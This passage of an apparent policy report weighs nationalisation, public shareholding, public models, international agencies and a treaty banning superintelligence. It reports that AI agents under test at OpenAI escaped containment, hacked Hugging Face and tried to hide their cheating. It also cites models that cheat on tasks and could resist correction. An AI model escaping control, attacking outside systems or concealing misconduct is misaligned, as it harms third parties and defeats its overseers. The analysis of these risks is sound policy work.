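The monopoly was much less successful at keeping secrets. Klaus Fuchs and other spies at Los Alamos passed the bomb's design to Moscow, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. Aschenbrenner cites the wartime nuclear partnership with Britain as a model for an alliance of democracies on AI, but Congress ended that partnership with the 1946 Act, within a year of the war's end. Britain built its own bomb by 1952.

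No American company could own a nuclear reactor until Congress loosened the government's monopoly in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, and the government kept ownership of the fuel for another ten years. The Atomic Energy Commission now had to both promote the civilian nuclear industry and regulate its safety. Critics thought it favoured promotion, and in 1974 Congress abolished it and gave the two jobs to separate agencies. A national AI project that also judged the safety of its own models would have the same conflict of interest.

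The railway takeover shows what a government can gain by merging competitors. By the end of 1917, loaded freight cars were piling up on the way to the Atlantic ports, and rival lines had little reason to share track or equipment. The new Railroad Administration pooled locomotives and cars, sent freight by the most direct route and ordered standardised equipment. The congestion eased during 1918. But costs rose with wages, and large increases in freight rates did not cover them. The government had also promised to pay the owners a yearly sum equal to their average operating income over the three years to June 1917, which added to the expense.

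Under that formula, which averages income over three years, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic would have any income for the government to match, however highly investors value them. OpenAI expected to lose $14 billion in 2026, according to internal documents that Lichtenberg cites, and Anthropic was only approaching its first profitable quarter in June.

The Post Office gained much less from running the telephones. It left the companies' managers largely in place and raised charges, including long-distance rates in January 1919. In April, striking telephone operators cut off most of New England's service for several days. More than eight of the twelve months of state control came after the armistice, so the takeover did little for the war effort it was meant to support.

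Both wartime takeovers ended on time, partly because Congress had tied them to the return of peace. An AI emergency might have no such clear end. The owners also got back much the same tracks and wires they had handed over. An AI developer that spent two years under state command would come back with new models built with rivals' secrets, and the government could keep copies of them all. The atomic monopoly is therefore the closest of the three cases to a national AI project in how hard it would be to undo. It is a weaker guide to how such a project would begin, because in 1946 the state had no nuclear industry with private customers and shareholders to displace.

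### What Washington lacks

The US government could outspend any company on atomic research in the 1940s, but it would start far behind private companies in AI. Epoch AI estimates that the private sector's share of global AI computing capacity rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. The computing power of public clusters grew by a factor of 1.8 a year, compared with 2.7 for private ones. If the remaining 20% is all public and both rates continue, the public share will fall to about 14% after one year and 10% after two. Those figures cover every government, so the US government's share is smaller.

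A budget on the scale of the Manhattan Project would fall well short of private investment in AI. At their peaks, the Manhattan and Apollo projects each cost 0.4% of American output a year, or about $100 billion today, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. Investment in AI infrastructure was 1.4% of output in the first quarter of 2026, three and a half times as much, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Unless Congress spent several times the share of output it spent on the bomb or the moon landings, a national project would have to take over this private spending or direct it.

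The gap in pay is even wider. According to a Fortune headline that ran beside Roytburg's *Mike Bloomberg warns Trump’s AI ownership plan would make ‘George Orwell blush’* (2026), Anthropic's share offering would make its average employee worth over $40 million, and at least 400 early hires worth $100 million or more. Most federal salaries top out just below $200,000, so the average employee's wealth would equal about 200 years of top civil-service pay. Schneier and Sanders would put the researchers on civil-service pay and let anyone dissatisfied leave. That might suit a public laboratory that wasn't racing anyone, but Aschenbrenner's project needs a few hundred of these people, and many of them no longer need a salary. Contractors can pay more than the civil service, which is one reason to expect a national project to use them.

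If research were automated, a government that held the weights and the chips would need fewer star researchers, though it would still need people who could tell whether the systems were doing what it asked. Its shortage of compute would then matter more than its shortage of staff.

The research organisation RAND has suggested a cheaper course than starting a project now. The United States would pay to keep its options open by tracking where compute is, training officials who understand the technology and preparing "break-glass" plans for a crisis. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarises the strategy in *Import AI 473* (Clark 2026). A government that had made these preparations would have some idea of what it was taking over if it took command of a developer. The Super Intelligence Force can do little of this work because it has no budget.

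## The case for public shareholding and publicly built AI

A government can also own shares in AI companies without running their laboratories, or build its own models. Supporters of these approaches want the public to gain from AI and have some say over it, but most don't want officials to direct frontier research. OpenAI's proposal would give the public 5% of each leading company. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would give it half the shares and half the votes. Nick Bostrom's proposal would spread ownership across the world and make it harder for the US government to seize the leading company.

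### Half of every class of share

Sanders argues that AI draws its value from humanity's books, code and conversations, so the public should own part of it. He introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the U.S. Senate on 18 June 2026. It would tax companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI computing equipment, large models or advanced robotics. They would pay the tax in newly issued shares, which would go into a public wealth fund.

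American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?*, a critique of the bill, explains how the bill would dilute existing owners. A company with 100 shares would issue 100 more to the Treasury, which would then hold half of the 200. An investor with ten of the original shares would go from owning 10% of the company to owning 5%. The Treasury would hold half of each class of share, including any special founders' shares with extra votes. If it received only ordinary shares, it could own half of a company with such founders' shares and still lose every vote. Under the bill, a founder with 60% of the votes would be left with 30%.

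The company would also owe the fund one share for every share it issued later, which would make raising money expensive. Suppose it sold $10 billion of new shares and its value rose by the same amount. The fund would still own half, so it would gain $5 billion at the expense of the existing private shareholders. In Anthropic's $81.3 billion offering in November, those shareholders would have lost more than $40 billion. Developers would have a strong reason to borrow for their data centres instead of issuing shares.

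A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would vote the shares and choose directors. The president would pick its members from lists supplied by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House, and could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct. No more than four could belong to one party, but if one party held the White House and both chambers, its leaders would still choose every name on the lists.

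With exactly half the votes, the commission could block anything that needs a majority but could pass nothing alone. In practice it would often have a majority of the votes cast, because some shareholders never vote. If the holders of a tenth of the private shares didn't vote, the commission would have 50 of every 95 votes cast, or nearly 53%. Its directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. Nobody could sue them for putting those goals ahead of profit.

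The bill would also give companies such as Google and Microsoft 90 days to separate their AI business from their other businesses. Cheng and Katzke counted the entanglement of the two among the main obstacles to a takeover, and 90 days is very little time to undo it.

Congress has not acted on the bill. FastDemocracy's *S 4825* (2026) records its referral to the Senate Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it, and BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) still listed it in committee in August. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to become law under a Republican Congress. The bill will lapse if it does not pass by early January.

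### Trump's partnership and OpenAI's 5%

On 5 June, three days after Sanders announced his plan, President Trump said that the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he told reporters, according to Lichtenberg. Ethan Zuckerman (2026) recalls in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that Trump promised later that month that the public would become "very rich", but neither remark amounted to a plan.

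His administration has bought into companies before. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* (2026) counts 30 announced deals worth $26.7 billion, spread over several agencies. The largest holding is about a tenth of Intel, a stake the government acquired with grant money left over from the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law to support American chipmaking. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reports that Intel's shares had risen by nearly 400% by July. But a deal with the AI companies would probably need an act of Congress.

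The Financial Times reported OpenAI's proposal that month. Altman suggested that each leading American developer put 5% of its shares into a fund modelled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays every resident a yearly dividend, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. He had raised the idea with Trump and with the commerce and treasury secretaries, according to Al Arabiya's *OpenAI discusses giving US government 5 pct stake* (2026). The Standard's *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5pc stake FT reports* (2026) says it was unclear whether other developers would agree. A person familiar with the talks told Axios they were very preliminary, and in late August Zuckerman was still writing about a fund that Trump might create.

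Critics asked why the government would want shares when it could simply tax the companies. One reason is that a tax on profits raises nothing from a company that makes none. OpenAI was still losing money when investors valued it at $852 billion, and shares would let the public benefit from that value before the company makes a profit. As an American precedent for taxes paid in kind, LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* cites a 1929 Supreme Court decision that let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells, which the state used to reseed its oyster beds. The decision is a better precedent for the form of payment than for the amount, because Sanders's tax, unlike Maryland's, would take half of a company's votes.

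### What each American would get

The table divides the stakes among about 340 million Americans. It uses OpenAI's $852 billion valuation from March and Anthropic's $1.3 trillion closing value in November. The last column applies the 5% yearly payout in Sanders's bill.

| Stake | Total value | Value per person | Yearly payout per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI | $42.6 billion | $125 | $6 |
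| 5% of Anthropic | $65 billion | $191 | $10 |
| 5% of both | $107.6 billion | $316 | $16 |
| 50% of OpenAI | $426 billion | $1,253 | $63 |
| 50% of Anthropic | $650 billion | $1,912 | $96 |
| 50% of both | $1.08 trillion | $3,165 | $158 |

The 5% plan would thus pay each American about $16 a year at current prices. In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, Senator Bernie Sanders' office promises over $1,000 a year. Most of the difference comes from the other businesses his bill would tax. A $7 trillion fund implies companies worth $14 trillion, and OpenAI and Anthropic account for only about 15% of that.

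It is also unclear where the cash would come from. Paying out 5% of a $7 trillion fund would take $350 billion a year, but under the bill no payout can require the fund to sell shares, and a company that makes no profit has little to pay in dividends. The commission could press companies for dividends, but that would leave them less money for research, including safety research. If the commission instead chose to sell a twentieth of its shares each year, its 50% stake in a company would shrink to 30% after ten years, and it would lose its power to block decisions.

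Sanders's office says the companies, not the government, would bear the losses if they lost value. That is true only in the sense that the government would have paid nothing for its shares. A fund that owned half of each company would bear half of any fall in value, which could reduce payments that households had come to rely on. Alaska's dividend fell from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025.

Norway's oil fund, which Zuckerman values at more than $390,000 per citizen, avoids much of this risk by investing oil revenue in thousands of companies around the world. An AI fund that kept its original shares would stay concentrated in AI companies. This makes some sense, because if AI takes people's jobs, the shares will probably be valuable just when those people need the income.

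The case for a fund is strongest if one developer wins. A fund with 5% of every leading company would own 5% of the winner without anyone having to guess which company that would be. If that company became worth $20 trillion, the stake would be worth about $2,900 per American. A government that waited until the winner was known would have to buy a stake at that price or acquire one through taxation, and the owner would have far more power to resist.

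### A regulator with shares

A government that owned part of OpenAI would profit from the company's releases while deciding whether to allow them. OpenAI made its offer days after the US government delayed the release of GPT-5.6, so the conflict of interest began before any shares were transferred. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the plan looked like a "political move" to win the administration's favour.

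The size of the public's stake could determine whether an official blocks a risky model. Suppose that blocking a model would cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, or $85 billion, and that releasing it carries a 1% chance of doing $1 trillion of damage to the public. The expected damage is $10 billion. Blocking the model would cost a fund with 5% of the company $4.3 billion, and a fund with half of it $42.6 billion. An official who compared only the fund's loss with the expected damage would block the release if the fund held 5% and allow it if the fund held half.

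Supporters can reply that the federal government already has such an interest because it taxes corporate profits at 21%. Once a company is profitable, the government gains more from its success through that tax than it would from a 5% stake. Few people think that taxing drug companies makes the government unable to regulate them. But a share price would show the cost of a regulator's decision within minutes, and voters who received cheques from the fund would have a direct reason to complain. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict of interest and is a discouraging precedent.

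The best remedy is to have different officials manage the shares and decide on model releases. Sanders's commission would sit in the Treasury, whereas under the FRONTIER Act the commerce secretary would rule on dangerous models. That separation is incomplete, since the same president appoints both, but it is better than none. A small non-voting stake, held by a body with no part in safety decisions, would reduce the conflict further. Equal stakes in every developer would also remove the temptation to favour the one company the government partly owned.

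Equal stakes also give a fund little reason to want companies to compete, because a fund that owns half of two rivals gains nothing when one takes customers from the other. American Action Forum warns that the fund's directors, who would share the same goals at every company, could coordinate the whole industry. This might help safety, because a common owner could ask all the developers to slow down together. But the Senate bill forbids the commission to vote its shares in any way that coordinates the competitive conduct of rival companies. On a plain reading, this could rule out a joint delay, which is perhaps the most useful thing such an owner could do.

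### Why shares give little control

In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders says that voting shares and equal representation on each board would give the public a direct role in determining AI's future. A 5% stake would not give it that role. Even half the board may not give the public enough control in an emergency. If a model fails a safety test a week before its launch and the directors split evenly, the deadlock stops the launch only if the company's rules require the board's approval. Otherwise, managers can go ahead.

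A government that mainly wants to stop dangerous launches would do better with a golden share or an ordinary law. Bostrom (2025) points out in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that the US government typically owns no shares in Lockheed Martin or Boeing but has a great deal of control over both. It is their main customer for weapons, issues their security clearances, places its own staff in their plants and can order them to put its contracts first.

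Supporters of the 5% plan can accept this, because their main aim is to share the gains. The criticism is more damaging to Sanders, who wants both money and control. His commission would have considerable influence over pay, automation and long-term strategy, but only while courts could enforce its voting rights under company law. A developer strong enough to defy the courts could ignore the commission's votes as easily as a regulator's order.

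### Bostrom's worldwide shareholders

Bostrom defines the public differently in his Open Global Investment model. He argues that one or more listed companies could develop AGI, with shares available to people and governments everywhere. The host government, presumably the American one, would regulate these companies and could block unsafe products or halt development. But it would give up some of its power to seize them by promising not to nationalise them, impose punitive taxes or make foreign shareholders sell. A tax like Sanders's would break those promises.

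Bostrom wants to give powerful people a financial reason to leave the company alone. A foreign government that owns part of an American developer has less cause to sabotage it or race against it. Rich and influential Americans with shares would resist a takeover at home. He also prefers property law, which courts and investors already understand, to an untested institution. His model is close to existing practice, and Anthropic's share offering has brought the industry closer to it since he wrote.

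He separates profits from votes by means of three classes of share. All of them earn the same profit, but a class A share has one vote, a class B share ten and a class C share 1,000. Anyone might buy class A, while only citizens of countries that accepted a framework for responsible AI could buy the others. Founders might receive class C. Bostrom gives these numbers only as an illustration. The following quantities would give each class a third of the votes:

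| Class | Shares | Votes per share | Total votes | Portion of all shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000,000 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 90.8% |
| B | 100,000 | 10 | 1,000,000 | 9.1% |
| C | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.09% |

The owners of class C would have a third of the power but less than a thousandth of the profits. Together with the owners of just over half of class B, they could outvote everyone else while owning under 5% of the company.

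Bostrom also suggests a high limit on any one country's holdings, such as 20%. The limit would have to apply to votes as well as shares. In the example, a country at the 20% limit would hold 220,200 shares. If these were all class A, it would have about 7% of the votes. If they included every class B and class C share, with the rest in class A, it would have about 71%.

Bostrom argues that his model would be fairer to the world than an American national project, which would exclude the 95.8% of people who live elsewhere. He compares them using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. He estimates it at 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide and 0.96 for a project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else.

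Bostrom's own share classes reduce that advantage. If a handful of founders hold class C and the other two classes are spread like shares in general, with a coefficient of 0.91, the coefficient for votes is 0.94. It would pass that of the national project if the founders' portion of the votes rose from a third to just over half. The comparison also leaves out that every adult American citizen can vote in elections, while someone too poor to buy shares has no vote in the company at all. Bostrom answers that governments, pension funds and charities could buy shares on behalf of such people, and that taxes on the company would benefit them too.

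The promises to investors are the weakest part of the design, because a government that believed its survival was at stake might break them. Bostrom suggests several ways to make that harder, such as placing data centres abroad. He also considers a remote switch controlled by several countries. If nine countries held keys and the American data centres needed regular signals from four of them to keep running, any six could shut the centres down by withholding theirs. The US government seems very unlikely to agree to this for a technology it regards as vital to its defence.

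Bostrom takes no side on whether there should be one company or several. In the single-company version, the government would help the company win through subsidies, restrictions on its rivals' chips and exemption from antitrust law. This would deliberately create a single winner and rely on regulation and scattered shareholders to restrain it. These shareholders would have a reason to oppose any expensive safety order. They would also have to live with an unsafe product, as Bostrom observes, but each would receive a private share of the profits while the danger fell on everybody.

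### Models built by public bodies

Under a public option, the government builds its own AI instead of acquiring companies or their shares. Ganesh Sitaraman and Alex Pascal make the case for this in *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024), a paper from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator. They argue that a government that depends on a few contractors for AI risks high prices and being locked in to one supplier. With its own computing, models and engineers, it would have an alternative and the expertise to judge what companies sell it. They also propose restraining private firms with rules like those for public utilities.

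Switzerland has tried this on a small scale. In September 2025 two public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open model trained on text in more than 1,000 languages. They published the training methods and data sources along with the weights, so outsiders can check how they made it. The wider research programme behind it had a grant of 20 million Swiss francs and more than 10 million hours of chip time on a public supercomputer. Assuming chip time costs $2 an hour, the whole programme cost about $45 million, less than half of one per cent of the AI spending that would put a company in the FRONTIER Act's top tier.

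Apertus is a useful public model, but it is far behind the frontier. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters (numerical weights) and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six computing operations per parameter per token, which gives a total of about 6 × 10²⁴. That is about a sixteenth of the minimum the FRONTIER Act sets for a frontier developer. At the growth rates Epoch AI found for public and private computing clusters, such a gap widens by half each year.

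California is at an earlier stage. SB 53 also provided for a consortium to design CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and others who can't afford commercial rates, but it made the work depend on the legislature approving funding separately.

By adapting the best open-weight model instead of training its own, a public body could stay some months behind the leading companies at a small fraction of the cost. But it would depend on companies, many of them Chinese, continuing to publish their weights. Payouts from a wealth fund could pay for a more independent programme. A five per cent stake in OpenAI and Anthropic would yield about $5.4 billion a year at Sanders's payout rate. That is over 100 times the estimated cost of the Swiss programme, but still small compared with what a leading developer spends.

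For many purposes, a public model doesn't need to be as good as the best private ones. A hospital or tax office could use one for routine work instead of paying a monopolist's price, and the engineers who built it could help regulators inspect private models. A public model would also keep basic services running if a dominant company withdrew its own. But a public model a year behind would be a poor defence if that company used its best systems against the state.

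## The case for international control or a ban

Every arrangement described so far leaves final authority with one country. Even in Bostrom's model of worldwide shareholders, the host government would regulate the company and could halt its work. If an American developer came to dominate everyone, American regulators or an American national project might make it answerable to Americans, but people in Brazil or Indonesia would still face a foreign power that nobody they had elected could restrain. Supporters of international control and supporters of a ban agree on this problem but disagree about whether any institution, however many countries belong to it, should build such powerful AI in the near future.

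### Four kinds of institution

International bodies already inspect dangerous facilities, keep dangerous equipment from spreading, build machines that no member could afford alone, and own shared infrastructure. Each has a possible counterpart in AI.

| Function | Existing model | How it works | Counterpart for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Sets safeguards for nuclear plants, inspects them and promotes peaceful uses | An agency that audits large data centres and training runs |
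| Restricting spread | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | Members export nuclear equipment only to countries that comply with the IAEA's safeguards | Advanced chips only for countries that accept inspection |
| Joint development | CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory | Members pool money for very expensive machines | A shared cluster for frontier training |
| Shared ownership | Intelsat, a satellite network | Members own the network and vote largely according to their use of it | Joint ownership of data centres or models |

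Inspections require less trust than a joint project to build AI. Inspectors can check how a rival uses its chips without learning much about its models, whereas partners in a joint project learn one another's secrets. Countries that would never build AI together might therefore still agree to inspections.

### Belfield's three international bodies

Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge combines the first three functions in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, a paper he wrote in 2024 and posted in July 2025. He would start with national rules for training runs above a compute threshold and then add three international bodies, each in phases.

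His International AI Agency would grow out of the government institutes that already test models. These institutes would first evaluate new frontier models, then share data and methods. Governments would agree on common safeguards at AI summits. The agency would then check whether companies were keeping their published promises, and try out remote monitoring. Inspectors would visit data centres only in the fifth phase.

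Belfield models this gradual approach on the IAEA. The agency was founded in 1957, but its first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and members did not agree on a model for full inspections until the early 1970s. Today 178 of the 193 UN members belong to the agency. An AI agency that developed at the same speed would probably be too late to restrain a single winner if one emerges on roughly the timescale that Kokotajlo or Erdil considers possible.

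The Secure Chips Agreement would give countries a reason to accept the agency's rules. In the first phase, governments would set up a registry of advanced chips, which would initially need reports from just six companies. In the second, they would make each holder legally responsible for any chip that went missing and audit some suppliers at random. In the third, manufacturers would build controls into the chips. In the last, members would refuse to sell advanced chips to countries outside the agency.

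One of the built-in controls would verify a chip's location. An inspector's computer would send the chip a coded challenge and time the response. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the response from a chip 8,000 kilometres from its registered site would arrive about 80 milliseconds late. Another control would stop a large training run from starting until several governments had approved it, which would give each of them a veto.

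Belfield thinks AI chips may be easier to control than nuclear equipment. Between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the dual-use nuclear goods under international export controls, whereas one to three companies dominate many steps in chipmaking. Chips also go out of date within a few years, so a country can't stockpile enough to stay at the frontier. But an agreement to control them would share the main political weakness of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which is that it divides the world into countries that are allowed to have a powerful technology and countries that aren't. It would also give China another reason to build its own supply chain. Another problem is that a government may come to value the chips as a source of revenue, as Washington's attempt to take a cut of certain chip exports suggests.

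The third body would be a partnership between the US government, its allies and the leading Western companies. Belfield compares it to the programme that developed the F-35 fighter, in which allies contributed money and received different levels of access. The partners would agree on a pilot project, train one frontier model and increase their investment with each new generation of chips if the previous stage went well. They would then bring in the remaining private and national projects, without a ban, by having the best chips sold first, and perhaps only, to the partnership. Finally, they would negotiate monitoring agreements with rivals such as China. Belfield rules out building AI jointly with China because of the risk of espionage.

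Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. The allied project comes first on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding hostility between states and resistance to misuse. It comes second on security and last on feasibility. The ranking on legitimacy is generous, because he expects the US government to make the decisions and to consult or merely notify its allies. The allies' main power would be to leave, and an ally that left late would already have handed over its money and expertise.

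Belfield admits that merging the other projects into one would be "a concentration of power", reducing perhaps four frontier projects to perhaps one. But he argues that rising costs are already concentrating the industry, and he calls for strong oversight, for example by Congress and the courts. Those institutions are American, so they would protect the citizens of allied countries only indirectly.

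### Votes that follow use

Belfield mentions Intelsat only in passing, but its voting rules let a dominant country share control gradually, which addresses the problem his partnership leaves open. When the United States and its partners founded Intelsat in 1964, America had most of the West's satellite technology. Comsat, a private company created by Congress, received 61% of the votes. Western European countries had 30.5%, and Australia, Canada and Japan had 8.5% between them.

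Important decisions needed the largest member's share of the vote plus at least 12.5 percentage points, a total of 73.5% at the start. Comsat could therefore block any important decision, but it needed some European support to pass one, since the three other countries would bring its total only to 69.5%.

Permanent rules that took effect in 1973 tied members' shares to their use of the network and capped each governor on the board at 40% of the votes. A major decision needed either two-thirds of the weighted votes, from at least four governors, or the support of all but three governors, whatever their shares. The American governor therefore needed at least three others to block a decision that the rest of the board wanted.

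Intelsat achieved global coverage in time for the 1969 moon landing, and more than 100 countries eventually joined. The American share fell as other countries used the network more. The members privatised it in 2001.

The United States could be this generous partly because it had separate military satellites, so losing a vote at Intelsat did not weaken its defences. A government would find it much harder to give up votes over a system that might decide a war. Voting by use would also give little influence to countries too poor to use much AI. The Soviet Union stayed outside Intelsat during the Cold War and sponsored a rival network, and a similar split would be a serious failure for an AI project meant to prevent a race.

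### The Baruch Plan

In 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, it offered to give them up and put atomic energy under international control. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) studied this episode for lessons about AI.

The idea of international control of nuclear weapons began before the first test. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr warned Churchill and Roosevelt about an arms race. In December 1945 Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on the subject. The following March, an American committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, advised by a group led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, finished a detailed plan. An international authority would control the world's uranium and run all the dangerous plants. No country would be allowed its own enrichment plant, so inspectors would not have to guess what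 one was for.

Bernard Baruch, the American representative, presented a modified version on 14 June 1946, telling the commission that it faced "a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). His version added punishments for violators that no country could veto. The United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working. Days later the Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko proposed that countries ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones before controls were in place. He also wanted to keep the veto.

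Either order would have endangered one side if the agreement collapsed halfway. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to admit inspectors and stop its own programme while America still had the bomb. Gromyko's would have required America to destroy its bombs without knowing whether the Soviet Union was building any.

The negotiations had failed by the end of the year. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that the failure had more than enough causes. The two governments expected very different things from an agreement and had conflicting interests around the world, and their mistrust had been growing since early 1945. By mid-1946 the American administration had also given up hope. A better draft would probably not have saved the plan. Diplomats kept haggling until the Soviet atomic test of 1949, according to the LessWrong post *you need to know about the baruch plan*, and the much weaker IAEA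 followed in 1957. Los Alamos National Laboratory, where scientists designed the first atomic bombs, still credits the plan with a legacy in nuclear safeguards.

Zaidi and Dafoe find some encouragement in the early attempt to put nuclear weapons under international control. A proposal that would normally have seemed naive became official policy within a year of Hiroshima, and some of its supporters were realists who cared mainly about national power. But such support can be cynical and can vanish quickly.

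Their comparison with AI is mostly discouraging. Governments controlled nuclear technology in its early decades, whereas companies develop AI and sell it throughout the economy. Nuclear tests and missiles are easier to detect than training runs. Hiroshima had shown everyone the danger, and there may never be such a clear warning about AI before it is too late. Additional nuclear weapons are worth much less once a country can reliably retaliate, but nobody knows of a similar point for AI. A leader in AI might therefore have more to gain from staying ahead, and its rivals more to fear. But today's great powers know more about one another, and their interests are less completely opposed. Zaidi and Dafoe also caution that this is a single case, and that one large shock might have changed its outcome.

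### Why some people want nobody to build it

The case for a ban rests on a different objection to the single winner. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody, whether at a company, a regulator or an international body, yet knows how to make a superintelligent system pursue human goals, so changing the owner would not remove the danger. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Barnett is one of them.

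Scher and colleagues start their argument with how developers make AI. A model's behaviour comes from an automated training process that adjusts billions or trillions of weights, not from code that engineers write line by line. Engineers cannot read most of the result, and they can't reliably give a model a particular goal or predict how it will act in unfamiliar situations. Users can still trick current models into evading their safeguards, and models sometimes cheat on tasks. Scher and colleagues expect much harder problems to appear only once a system is capable enough to stop people from correcting it.

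In July 2026, AI agents being tested at OpenAI escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that there were over a thousand agents and that they tried to hide their cheating. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, an announcement from Senator Sanders's office. The incident shows that a leading developer can lose control of its systems for a time, though it doesn't prove that a superintelligence could never be controlled.

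Scher and colleagues note that many experts put the risk of human extinction from AI at around 10%, and they consider even that unacceptable. They add that regulators in other industries impose strict precautions against far less likely accidents that would kill far fewer people. But a ban is justified only if it reduces the risk by more than the alternatives would, and by enough to outweigh the medical and economic benefits that people would lose while it lasted. Someone could accept the 10% figure and still prefer regulation if they expected a ban to collapse after five years and the race to resume with more chips in the world.

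The ban would be temporary. Governments might lift it once researchers had spent years building a record of solving alignment problems and a globally monitored project was ready to proceed cautiously. A successful ban would therefore eventually need an institution much like those that supporters of international control want now.

### A treaty with a compute limit

Earlier proposals also called for a treaty limit on compute. Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide ban on training above an agreed amount of compute. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) added an agency like the IAEA that could lower the limit as algorithms improved, and export controls on countries that refused to join. The draft by Scher and colleagues would also restrict research and track down chips that companies have already bought.

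| Operations in a new training run | Rule | 
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No permission needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |

The upper limit is a hundredth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold for a frontier developer. It would have stopped Switzerland from training Apertus, which is far from superintelligent but took about six times as many operations as the limit allows. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how large a dangerous training run would be, and setting it too high could be disastrous. People could still use existing models and train specialised ones, such as those for self-driving cars.

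The United States and China would lead the agreement through an executive council, which could add other powerful states. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Governments would look for hidden chips through sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and intelligence.

The limit on chips isn't enough, because better algorithms reduce the computation needed to train a model. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak and perhaps half that in practice. Sixteen of them would need about two weeks to reach the monitoring threshold and four years to reach the banned level. But if algorithms improve threefold a year, then a year from now the same 16 chips could train a model as capable as today's banned ones in 16 months, and a year later in about five months.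 At the fastest rate Barnett cites, sixtyfold a year, the training would take less than a month after one year of improvement.

The treaty would therefore also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable. Progress can also come in sudden jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, saved about two years of ordinary progress. Governments would interview the people able to contribute to the banned research, probably only thousands or tens of thousands, and protect whistleblowers. Inspectors would check that permitted training runs used only approved methods. These controls would be unusually intrusive for a scientific field, and their designers acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

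Part of the design may already be out of date. Scher and colleagues wanted governments to act before anyone trained a model that could do much of the work of AI research. Once such models exist, governments have to monitor how people run them as well as how companies train new ones, and Scher and colleagues describe this extra monitoring as more invasive. METR estimated in November that AI accounts for most of Anthropic's recent acceleration, so a treaty signed now would probably need it.

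### Who would enforce it

A ban must be global to last. In 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. An agreement between only those two countries might last a couple of years before a third country caught up. Members of a global agreement would first use diplomacy and sanctions against a country that broke the rules. If those failed, they could take other steps to "disrupt, slow, or impede" its work, a phrase that could cover anything from cyberattacks to bombing.

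These threats are more credible against a small country than against China or the United States, the treaty's two leaders. The draft contains no obvious remedy if either one expels the inspectors. Baruch's proposal to abolish the veto would not have solved this problem, because attacking a nuclear power would be dangerous even with the votes to authorize it. The two leaders' compliance would depend mainly on each government believing that a renewed race would be worse for itself than continued restraint.

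It would also leave little time to respond. A government that took over a monitored data centre with 100,000 H100 chips, each working at half its peak speed, could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the treaty's limit, in about 23 days. Scher and colleagues considered shutting down the chips and the factories that make them, which might lengthen that delay to a decade or more. Their proposal keeps the chips running so that people can go on using existing AI.

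The other common objection is that the treaty would create the surveillance it is supposed to prevent. Its designers concede that governments could abuse centralised data centres and lists of researchers. They reply that without a treaty, control of superintelligence might fall to between one and ten people, with far fewer checks. This is a good argument for preferring the treaty to an unregulated race, but a weaker one for preferring it to Belfield's agency, which would inspect large data centres without banning research or tracking researchers.

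### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

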